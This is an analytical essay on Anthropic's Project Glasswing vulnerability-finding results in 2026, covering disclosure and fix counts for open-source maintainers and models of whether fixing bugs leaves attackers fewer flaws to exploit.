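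Outsiders can't reproduce this count from public records. Thirty-three organisations reported more vulnerabilities in four months than the world entered in the CVE catalogue in ten. Both figures could be right, because a company doesn't usually need a public record for a flaw in its internal software or one it catches before release. But this means that most of the 129,000 aren't in public records. "Verified" here means that the partners, or somebody working with them, had confirmed the flaws, and Anthropic's critics can't examine a sample.

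In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) had already objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He thought there was "something fishy" about the data and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details while the flaws remain unfixed, and it has promised to publish more once users have installed the patches. It could safely release some totals sooner, such as the number of serious flaws each partner has found and fixed.

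A later count of the public results doesn't resolve the disagreement. By November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. That is a useful measure of Anthropic's public contribution, but it probably misses most of what the partners did, because a partner that finds a flaw in its own product doesn't have to credit the model.

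Punto Informatico reports that organisations in the survey had released just over 9,300 patches, equal to only about 7% of the 129,000 vulnerabilities. The share of flaws fixed could be much higher, because one patch can fix several flaws and a company may not count a fix to its own website as a patch. Partners may also have sensibly started with the 33,000 most serious flaws. But if most of the 129,000 were still open in October, even companies with paid staff and full control of their code were finding flaws faster than they fixed them.

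Anthropic (2026) wrote on 8 October that Glasswing partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It announced further help for infrastructure operators and open-source projects, including sending engineers to work on site with the people who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks.

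## Reports to open-source maintainers and how many get fixed

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who never asked anyone to scan their code. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects while its partners worked on their own products, and it took responsibility for reporting the findings to maintainers. For these projects, premise 2 depends on people checking and reporting each finding, and on maintainers having time to fix it.

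### The scan in May 2026

On 22 May Anthropic published figures for each step.

| Stage on 22 May 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Checked and real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Checked, real and serious | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Reported serious flaws with a patch | 75 |

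Suppose the overflow in the image library was one of the 6,202 serious candidates. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, would have to reproduce the crash, rate its severity again, look for an existing fix and write a report for the maintainer. By 22 May they had done this for only 28% of the candidates, so a person would probably not have reviewed the overflow yet.

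Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers and had confirmed another 827 that it hadn't yet reported. It reported about 175 of the 530 without a human check because some maintainers wanted findings straight from the model, so only the model had rated those 175 as serious.

Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 candidates were real and serious. That assumes the unchecked candidates are real and serious as often as the checked ones, so the estimate may be too high if the firms checked the most convincing candidates first.

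Anthropic gave three reasons why there were so few patches. It was still early in maintainers' usual 90 days. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without publishing an advisory, in which case Anthropic had to use Claude to search for the patch. And its reports were adding to the work of already overworked maintainers. Several said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

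Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include bugs that already had a patch, so it probably understates how long fixes take. A flaw that takes four months to fix could hardly have appeared in it by May.

### The position in November

Anthropic's public dashboard gives the totals for 2 November. These totals cover every severity level and several Claude models, so they aren't directly comparable with May's 530 reports and 75 patches.

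| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic had therefore sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Maintainers had replied to 71% of them and fixed 12%.

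Some of the delay occurs before maintainers receive a report. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings but had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Others had already reported some of the remaining 4,147, but Anthropic says that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

### 217 fixes or 629

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck who has audited Anthropic's disclosures since April, counted far fewer fixes. In November VulnCheck published his finding that 217 of the flaws had been fixed, and called the result "a staggering failure".

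Garrity got his number by counting the entries marked as fixed in the ledger, a list on the same website as the dashboard. It has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. An entry starts as a hash and a date, and shows more details as the finding moves through disclosure.

The dashboard's total of 629 fixes includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Lbath and colleagues split this total by how Anthropic sent the reports. Maintainers had fixed 464 of the 1,871 reports that a firm had reviewed (25%) and 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly (5%). These figures add up to the dashboard's 5,087 reports and 629 fixes, although the dashboard groups nine of the reports differently.

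The ledger and the dashboard list almost the same number of flaws reported by Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the rest of Garrity's count, 4,866 entries that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. Adding the 217 makes 5,083, four fewer than on the dashboard. The two sources differ on which of these flaws now have a patch.

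Part of the gap could be delay. The ledger names a project only after the disclosure period ends, which can be about 45 days after the patch. It may also wait until then to mark a flaw as fixed, since Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, was able to name the projects behind all 202 fixes that the ledger showed in September. But the dashboard already counted 421 patches in early September. The 45 days for those patches should have ended by the end of October, and the ledger still showed only 217 fixes.

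Poor record-keeping may also explain some of the gap. In September Garrity found 82 CVE records in the main ledger but only 70 in the separate list of CVEs, and a similar mismatch for GitHub's security advisories. A CVE record doesn't prove that a patch exists, but the 442 records he traced to Anthropic also suggest that 217 is too low. The figure of 629 is probably more accurate, though outsiders can't check it flaw by flaw while many entries remain hidden.

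The two counts also give opposite impressions of recent progress. Between September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208.

### Why the number of candidates is the wrong denominator

VulnCheck compared 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives a fix rate of 0.6%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Maintainers had not been told about almost 33,000 of them.

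The share of candidates that have been fixed is therefore a poor measure of how well maintainers respond. If Anthropic ran its models for another week and produced 10,000 more candidates, the share would fall even if every maintainer worked faster. It does show how far the search is ahead of the rest of the work, and that gap is a fair criticism of a programme that promised to secure software.

The share of reports with a fix, 12%, is a better measure, but many of the reports were recent. The ledger listed about 2,300 reported findings in September and 5,083 in November, so more than half of the reports listed in November were probably less than 90 days old, and some of those will still be fixed.

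### Duplicates and the true positive rate

By November Anthropic had marked about 1,650 ledger entries as duplicates, up from two in September, and had withdrawn 419. Over the same period its true positive rate rose from 91.4% to 94.2%, which Garrity found suspicious. He also took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue.

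The ledger's definitions don't support that reading of the duplicates. A duplicate is a finding that is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, while an entry that repeats an issue already known to others counts as withdrawn. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and the finding gets a new hash, so some of the 419 reflect only such edits. Better evidence for Garrity's concern is that in September he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

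Duplicate reports can waste a maintainer's time without lowering the true positive rate. In the image library, the faulty multiplication could cause separate crashes when the user inverts the colours, rotates the picture or shrinks it, and a model might report these as three flaws. If it also reported six other real flaws and one false one, nine of its ten findings would be real, and the rate would be 90%. But the maintainer would have only seven flaws to fix and would have to work out that three of the reports had the same cause.

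Most of the duplicates were probably never included in the 94.2% rate, which covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. In early October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports directly to maintainers, according to Poireault. By November that total had dropped to 3,225, and Anthropic explains that it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The drop is about as large as the number of duplicates. If the duplicates came from these unreviewed reports, they made up about a third of them.

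The more serious limitation is that the firms' count of real vulnerabilities includes bugs that were already known and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic calls the count only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

An earlier collaboration with Mozilla shows how much the definition matters. All 112 bugs that Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers were real, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that only 22 were vulnerabilities. Mozilla had to look at about five reports for each vulnerability, even though none was a false alarm in the usual sense.

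Maintainers also gave lower severity ratings than Claude did. Among the ledger entries that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

### How the programmes compare

Lbath and colleagues compiled the share of reports that maintainers fixed from several programmes, some of which predate language models. One is syzbot, which automatically fuzzes the Linux kernel and reports crashes to the kernel's developers.

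| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain, to February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
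| XBOW on HackerOne, to June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Small programmes that choose their reports carefully have high fix rates, as does OSS-Fuzz, which is already part of its projects' workflow. When outsiders send large numbers of reports, most go unfixed. Kernel developers left about three quarters of the crashes reported by syzbot unfixed after 90 days, which shows that this problem predates AI.

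The table can't establish that Anthropic should send fewer and better reports, because the programmes differ in so many other ways. Big Sleep spread its few reports over about two years, so maintainers had much longer to deal with most of them than with Anthropic's. OSS-Fuzz tests projects that chose to join, and each of its reports comes with an input that makes the program fail. The targets, the seriousness of the flaws and the share of false reports also vary.

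Anthropic's two rows are more comparable, since the same models found the flaws. Flaws reviewed by a firm were fixed at five times the rate of those reported directly. But the firms work on the most serious findings first, while in May the model rated only 175 of the 1,129 directly sent bugs as high or critical. Maintainers would be right to leave the others for later. False reports also lower the direct rate, because they contain nothing to fix. Even if half of the direct reports were false, maintainers would have fixed only about 10% of the real ones.

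To measure the effect of review, Anthropic could take a batch of similar findings, have firms review a random half, and send all of them to the same maintainers at the same time.

Human review doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Patch the Planet's findings also go through human review, and the share that has been fixed is no higher than for Anthropic's reviewed reports.

### What maintainers say about the reports

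In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, lead maintainer of the download tool curl, complained of "death by a thousand slops", meaning a stream of plausible but worthless AI-written reports that took hours to refute. Only about 5% of the reports curl received that year proved valid. In January 2026 the project closed its bug bounty, which had paid outsiders for valid reports.

The reports then improved, and later in 2026 Stenberg described a high volume of good ones, though mostly about flaws of low or medium severity. A maintainer can dismiss obvious nonsense in minutes but may need an evening to check a careful report of a possible flaw in an obscure feature.

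Mythos Preview's own results on curl have been poor. Its first scan, in the spring, produced five findings: one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. By 6 November Anthropic had sent curl 45 reports, and Stenberg gave the results for 34 of them. He had judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity, while nine were still undecided. Vulnerabilities therefore made up 24% of the 25 reports with a verdict, compared with the 94.2% that Anthropic reports for its reviewed findings.

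Several things could explain the difference. VulnCheck says the curl reports came from a new service that sends findings without human review, so the firms had no chance to remove the bad ones. Stenberg was also judging whether each report described a vulnerability in curl, a stricter test than whether the bug exists. And curl is a small, heavily examined program, so a model may have little left to find and may be wrong more often. One project can't establish a general rate, but this one is a reason not to apply the 94.2% to unreviewed reports.

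OpenSSL had a better experience with Anthropic's reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that the reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially liked reports with a working exploit, which an engineer can verify at once. OpenSSL also has a company behind it, so it is better able than most projects to handle the reports it receives.

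Linux kernel maintainers have changed their rules and now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public, according to Lbath and colleagues. A public report reaches everyone who might write the fix, and nobody has to keep the bug secret for 90 days. But it also reveals the flaw to attackers before a patch exists. That risk is reasonable only if attackers could easily have found the same bug.

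Some developers expect the surge in vulnerability reports to pass once models have searched the existing code, a view that came up around the kernel maintainers' 2026 summit. That depends on how many flaws are left.

### Anthropic's OSS Scanner

Anthropic agrees with its critics that checking findings takes too long. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026), the company said it had been able to review only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. In response, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a project the model's findings without human review.

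Core maintainers apply through GitHub, and Anthropic favours established projects that matter to infrastructure or to users' security. Root.cz's *Anthropic má bezplatný test zranitelností pro open source software*, a Czech news item, reported about 240 sign-ups within a day or so of the launch. It also mentions a developer who maintained one Linux kernel driver and asked whether to enrol the driver or the entire kernel.

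Projects that join get an initial scan and receive reports by email. Each report describes the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and includes a proposed fix if the model has one. Later scans look for new flaws and for old ones that the first scan missed. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs an attacker might control and how the project rates severity. The volunteer with the image library could tell it to distrust every picture file but trust the settings file, which only the user can edit. Instructions like these could prevent some reports like those Stenberg rejected.

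Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes Anthropic's warning that reports may be "incorrect or invalid". In an early test, professional testers assessed 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical, from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. This is a much better result than curl's, but Anthropic published it, and the testers were not the projects' own maintainers.

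Garrity objects that the service leaves checking the findings to the people Glasswing was supposed to help. That is true, but maintainers have to request the service and can pause or leave at any time. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), unreviewed findings also don't carry a 90-day deadline. A deadline may begin only if Anthropic later validates the report.

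A more basic limitation is that Anthropic intends OSS Scanner for teams that already keep up with confirmed serious reports and have time for more. It removes Anthropic's bottleneck for the projects that are coping best, but doesn't help overloaded ones, such as a project run by a volunteer with one free evening a week.

Anthropic did not reply to Poireault's request for comment on Garrity's November audit. In its published material, it has corrected its totals and explained most of its terms, but it still hasn't explained why its ledger and dashboard show different numbers of fixes.

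### Shorter deadlines

On 16 November Anthropic announced that it will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes the details of serious flaws reported from 1 January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. For other flaws, maintainers will get 45 days. Anthropic says it is shortening the deadlines because it is increasingly likely that someone else will find the same flaws. Google's Project Zero is also shortening its deadline, which will reach 30 days in January 2028.

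Even vendors with paid staff often take three to four months, so thirty days will be hard for many volunteers. When they miss the deadline, the flaw will be public before users have a patch. Anthropic acknowledges that the change could increase pressure on maintainers and promises to send a patch or a temporary protection with each report where possible. It will negotiate the schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The new deadlines don't apply to unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner.

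Maintainers are already missing the current deadline. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave them 30 more days for serious bugs that were still unfixed after 90 days.

### Paying for repair

Anthropic helps fund the open-source security project Alpha-Omega and is partnering with it to help maintainers process and triage reports. This is the right kind of help, but Anthropic's updates don't give the number of reports or fixes that have resulted.

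Maintainers merged 69% of Patch the Planet's patches but have fixed only 24% of the 2,118 flaws it reported. Both rates could be true if most of the reports came without a patch. Even if all 506 fixes came from the programme's patches, and each patch fixed one flaw, a 69% merge rate would mean it submitted only about 730 patches. In that case, writing patches for more of the reported flaws might help users more than finding new ones, provided that maintainers accepted the additional patches as readily.

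Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a fix into the costs of searching for vulnerabilities, checking the results, preparing a repair, and having the maintainer review and release it. Language models have made the search cheap, but the people who check the results haven't become cheaper, and their time can easily cost as much as the model. For the 112 Firefox reports, the researchers assume that an expert needs between half an hour and two hours per report and costs $100 to $250 an hour. Checking would then cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or about $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 vulnerabilities. These figures are illustrative, since neither Mozilla nor Anthropic has published the actual hours.

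They argue that whoever runs the search should also pay for checking the results and drafting the fixes before contacting the maintainer. Companies that depend on open-source software would be the natural ones to pay. Success would then mean more accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company sends the volunteer 100 raw reports, of which 40 are real. She spends an hour checking each report and four hours on each fix, so the 40 fixes take her 260 hours. If the company checks the reports itself and sends only the 40 real ones, each with a test and a patch, she might need two hours to review each patch. The 40 fixes would then take her 80 hours, and she could fix about three times as many flaws in the same time.

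Patches save maintainers time only if they are good. Patches that pass automated tests are often wrong, and a maintainer who has learned to distrust them will spend much more than two hours on each. Someone who knows the code would have to review them first, and the engineers Anthropic has promised or those from Patch the Planet could do this. A maintainer can work out one undocumented fix but not a hundred, so Pesoli and colleagues also want each patch to come with an explanation of what it changes and what it might break.

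Lbath and colleagues advise funders to spend more on reviews, patches and backports (fixes adapted to older versions of a program) than on finding more vulnerabilities. They present this as their own untested deduction.

Cutting back the search could leave flaws for attackers to find once they have an equally good model. A longer list also lets maintainers start with the worst problems, but only if somebody sorts it. Anthropic already has up to 4,147 confirmed findings still unreported through its review firms, and tens of thousands more that nobody has checked. These could keep reviewers and patch writers busy for a long time without another scan.

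## Whether fixing bugs leaves fewer for attackers

Suppose the volunteer fixes the overflow in her image library. If an attacker already knew about it, or would have found it next month, the fix leaves him one fewer flaw to exploit. If nobody else would have found it, the fix protects nobody and may put users at risk, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch. Premise 3, the claim that repairs leave attackers with markedly fewer flaws to find, therefore depends on how many flaws exist and how often two parties find the same one.

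In a 2014 essay on whether American hackers should fix the flaws they find or exploit them, Bruce Schneier wrote that the effect of fixing them depends on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Each fix removes a noticeable share of what attackers could find if vulnerabilities are sparse, but attackers can just use another if they are plentiful. His later essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, still lists the number of vulnerabilities among the unknowns that will decide whether AI helps attackers or defenders.

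### Two early studies of depletion

If fixing flaws depletes a program's supply of them, people should find fewer over time. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), looked for such a decline in a public database of vulnerabilities. He followed single releases of four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Developers no longer add features to a single release, so it gains few new flaws. None of the four releases showed a clear downward trend in discoveries. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and discoveries declined significantly only for the 1999 group.

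These results don't prove that the supply of flaws never shrinks. The data contained only 39 flaws for FreeBSD 4.0, so few that a slow decline could easily go unnoticed. Rescorla claimed only that he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery. But where he had to make doubtful assumptions, he mostly chose ones that favoured finding a decline.

He also asked when it is worth telling anyone about a flaw. Publishing a fix leads to attacks on machines that don't have it yet, at a cost he called C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case the attacker first exploits it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, and the public attacks follow once the secret is out. If *p* is the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, disclosure lowers the expected cost only when

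*p* × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose the public attacks would cost $10 million and the secret ones $2 million. Disclosure then saves money only if the probability of rediscovery is above 83%. For software that updates itself quickly, the public attacks might cost only $500,000, and the threshold would drop to 20%. The case for silence is much weaker when a developer expects everyone to have an equally good model within a year, because an attacker could then be far more likely to find the flaw than in 2005.

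Ozment and Schechter's 2006 study of OpenBSD, whose developers had audited its code for years, did find a decline. Lbath and colleagues cite it alongside Rescorla's study as evidence that the question remains open.

A falling rate of discovery can mean that people are running out of flaws they know how to find, even though a better method would find many more. The TCP flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD in 2026 had been in the code since 1998, so it was already there when Ozment and Schechter published their study. The same search produced several dozen other findings.

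The extreme version of the plentiful view is that the supply of vulnerabilities is endless. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense. Fractions are dense because there is always another one between any two. If vulnerabilities were like that, fixing any finite number would not use them up.

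### How often two parties find the same flaw

In a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart estimated that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At a constant rate, about 1.4% would be rediscovered within a 90-day disclosure period and 44% within ten years. Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated a higher rate the same year.

The rate depends heavily on the software. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports that in a model the security researcher Katie Moussouris worked on, 9% of bugs overlapped between attackers and defenders in young software, but only 0.8% did in mature software. If those are the shares of defenders' finds that attackers also have, fixing 1,000 bugs would take about 90 from attackers in young software and eight in mature software. Moussouris proposed rewarding people for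 building better bug-finding tools, which she thought would shrink attackers' stockpiles faster than paying for individual bugs, especially in mature software.

A high rediscovery rate makes keeping a flaw secret for 90 days dangerous, which is why Anthropic is shortening its deadlines. It also makes each fix more valuable, because an attacker is more likely to have found the same flaw. If the rate were as low as 0.8%, maintainers could take longer to fix flaws, and most of their fixes would make no difference to attackers.

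### Estimating how many flaws remain

Researchers can also estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one search of a program finds 100 bugs and a second, independent search finds 80. If the first search also found 20 of those 80, it seems to have found a quarter of all the bugs, so there are about 400. If it found only two of them, it seems to have found one in forty, which suggests a total of about 4,000. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the number of bugs that both searches found.

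Suppose the maintainers fix every bug the two searches found, and an attacker then runs a search that would have found 80 bugs in the original program.

| Overlap | Estimated total | Fixed | Remaining | Attacker still finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 160 | 240 | 48 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 178 | 3,822 | 76 |

The maintainers do almost the same amount of work in both cases, but their fixes remove 40% of the attacker's finds in the first and about 4% in the second. Even 48 vulnerabilities are a lot, because an attacker may need only one good one to break in. Rescorla cites earlier work by Anderson, who argued that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours attackers because finding one is much easier than finding them all.

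This estimate assumes that every bug is equally likely to turn up in each search, and that finding it in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. Language models probably violate both assumptions. Models with similar training may find and miss the same kinds of mistake. Suppose a program has 4,000 bugs, but today's models can find only 400 of them. Two searches might find 100 and 80 bugs, with 20 in common, and the method would give a total of 400, a tenth of the true number.

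That error may not matter much to defenders at first. If attackers use similar models, they are searching among the same 400 bugs, so each fix removes a useful share of what they can find. If both sides would find exactly the same 100, fixing those leaves attackers with nothing to find. The other 3,600 bugs remain a danger if attackers get a model that can recognise them or hire a person who already can.

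The way people run a search can also make the estimate too high. Anthropic gave each run of Mythos Preview a different file to concentrate on, partly to avoid duplicates. Two runs on different files may find none of the same bugs even if the program contains few.

### When both sides search harder

A more capable model helps both sides find more flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled what this does to the number of zero-days attackers have. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attackers find *A* of them and the defenders find *D*, with neither number larger than *N*. If the two sides' finds are independent, the expected number that only the attackers know is

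*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defenders missed. The table gives the result when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws found by each side | Zero-days if *N* = 400 | Zero-days if *N* = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 40 |
| 100 | 75 | 98 |
| 200 | 100 | 190 |
| 300 | 75 | 278 |
| 400 | 0 | 360 |

At first, better searching gives attackers more zero-days, because attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws. The number of zero-days starts to fall only once each side finds more than half of the flaws, or 2,000 out of 4,000, and it reaches zero when defenders find them all. So the same improvement in AI models could make users of one program safer and put users of another in more danger.

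A head start lets defenders find more flaws than attackers. If defenders have found 200 of the program's 400 flaws and attackers can still find only 40, the attackers have just 20 zero-days. Once the attackers can also find 200, they have 100 zero-days, nearly three times as many as when each side had found 40. That is still fewer than the 200 they would have without the defenders' work, but a head start that ends with half the flaws unfound would not restore the safety users had before the new models arrived.

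In the model, defenders gain an advantage if they can find most of the flaws faster than developers add new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may be more likely than people to find the same flaws as each other, which would also help defenders. Their simple version assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. The second assumption is far from true in open source, where maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported by November, so *D* should count installed fixes instead of findings.

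Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, looked instead at how quickly a search runs dry. In their model, the rate of discovery after *t* weeks is

*C* × *t*^(−α)

*C* sets the initial rate, and the exponent α sets how quickly the rate falls. The total number of finds approaches a limit if α is above 1; otherwise it keeps growing until the program has no flaws left.

Earlier experiments gave exponents of 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for the combined efforts of people in bug bounty programmes. Lohn and Jackson's technical companion paper also includes a hypothetical AI system with an exponent of 0.04, which would be better than people at finding new flaws after the easy ones are gone. The totals below use their parameters in the formula and count from the end of the first week.

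| Searcher | α | Found in one year | Found in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer | 3 | 43 | 43 |
| People in a bug bounty programme | 0.4 | 97 | 416 |
| More creative AI system | 0.04 | 271 | about 2,520 |

Defenders who speed up a fuzzer can find nearly everything it will ever find, perhaps before they release the program. A more creative searcher keeps finding flaws for years after release, and attackers can exploit each one until users install the fix. Lohn and Jackson therefore recommend research into tools that search faster, and caution about tools that search more creatively. In their model, defenders have the advantage when the exponent is above 1 and they finish searching before the program ships.

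That advice is hard to apply to Mythos Preview, which seems valuable because it is creative. It found bugs that people and fuzzers had missed for decades, which suggests a small exponent much more than a large one. The mathematical model also doesn't distinguish between defenders' and attackers' searches. If only defenders have Mythos Preview, they can fix some of the bugs it finds before attackers learn of them, which is the reason for restricting it.

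An exponent measured for one model may also be useless for predicting what the next model will find. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with Opus 4.6 when Mythos Preview found 271 more vulnerabilities, and Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. If attackers later get a model that improves on Mythos Preview as much as Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6, they could find many vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview missed.

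### What the 2026 records can show about exhaustion

Lbath and colleagues found that the number of new CVE records had more than doubled in a year. But the amount of searching also increased, so the count could have risen even if flaws were becoming scarcer. To tell whether they are, we would need to know how many flaws are found for a given amount of effort, and nobody records how many hours or how much computing went into all these searches.

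A crude substitute is the number of records per finder. Among records that credit somebody, Lbath and colleagues counted 2.6 times as many distinct finders as a year earlier but only 2.1 times as many records, so records per finder fell by about a fifth. Many of the finders were new, however, and a newcomer with a single report lowers the average even if flaws are just as common.

Severity is somewhat more informative, because the share of serious flaws should fall if they are running out first. Instead, the share of records rated critical or high was 56% from July to October 2026, up from 46% in 2025. The rise also appears when Lbath and colleagues compare only the same issuers and the same types of flaw, so a change in who publishes records doesn't explain it. Issuers could still have started rating similar flaws as more severe.

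Old code is probably the best public test of whether fixing bugs leaves fewer to find, because code that doesn't change gains no new flaws. From July to October 2026, people reported critical or high-severity flaws at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate, so earlier searches had missed many serious flaws. But a successful clean-up would also begin with such an increase, since a good new method finds many old flaws before it runs out of them. If fixing bugs is reducing the supply, reports of old flaws should later fall even though people keep searching at least as hard.

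Lbath and colleagues see no sign of that fall yet. They know the age of most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of those elsewhere, so depletion could have begun in some programs without appearing in their data.

The duplicates that VulnCheck counted in Anthropic's ledger are repeats among Anthropic's own findings, so they can't show how often an attacker would find the same flaws. Anthropic's new OSS Scanner could provide better data for a capture-recapture estimate because it scans the same projects repeatedly. If a second scan of unchanged code found mostly the same flaws as an independent first scan, the code would probably contain few other flaws that the model could find.

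In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed date for publishing the details. RAND's estimate implies only about a 0.7% chance that somebody else would find a given flaw within six weeks. But issuers published 16,949 vulnerability records that month. If each of those flaws had the same 0.7% chance, about 110 of them would have had a second finder within six weeks. Three parties finding the same flaw should be much rarer, but one case can't establish that the rate has risen. Moussouris's article about the episode for her company, Luta Security, is titled *PHP2Shell: Multiparty disclosure, same as it ever was*.

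The PHP case shows that defenders sometimes fix a flaw that attackers already know about. The attackers may have found it themselves, or they may have learned of it while the three parties were arranging the disclosure. If the information leaked, the case is not evidence of how often attackers and defenders independently find the same flaws.

Even a large drop in undiscovered flaws would not stop most break-ins. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report, which found that attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches, by misusing passwords and other credentials in 22%, and by phishing in 16%. Many of the exploited vulnerabilities already had fixes. Attackers who can no longer easily find a zero-day can turn to other methods, so fixing a flaw prevents less damage than attackers could have done with it.

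### Whether the surge will end

Several practitioners expect the surge to end once models have gone through the existing code. One of them, Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, posted a conceptual graph of the surge in August 2026. The same view came up at the Linux maintainers' summit. Anthropic's Jason Clinton wrote in October that things would "get a lot worse before they get better".

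Lbath and colleagues sketched how the surge might end. Records that credit an AI system had been growing 8.8-fold a year. In the sketch, the rate of new records peaks when the practitioners expect the surge to end, then halves every 10 to 24 months, based on what happened after fuzzing and code audits were introduced. Two years after the peak, the rate would be between a fifth and a half of its maximum. The scenario isn't evidence that the surge will end, because the date of the peak came from people who already believed it would.

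Chauvin argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that severe vulnerabilities are often easy to spot for someone who is looking for them and reading the right code. He thinks Mythos Preview found many vulnerabilities that were easy to find. If he is right, defenders could fix most of the severe flaws fairly quickly, leaving mainly subtle or minor ones. He expects this to favour defenders in the long run, after a dangerous period in which many users still haven't installed the fixes.

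The software engineer Alex Gaynor disagrees in his July essay *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*. Lbath and colleagues describe both it and *Approaching zero bugs?*, by curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg, as arguments that fixing one bug at a time doesn't converge.

Both sides could be right. The surge will end if models clear most of the backlog in old code, even if people keep finding a smaller number of flaws forever. The answer may also differ between programs. Stenberg has confirmed only a few of Anthropic's reports on curl, all minor. This may be because curl, a small and heavily examined program, has few serious flaws left, or because the model is bad at searching it. Firefox, with its 271 vulnerabilities, was still far from having few serious flaws in the spring.

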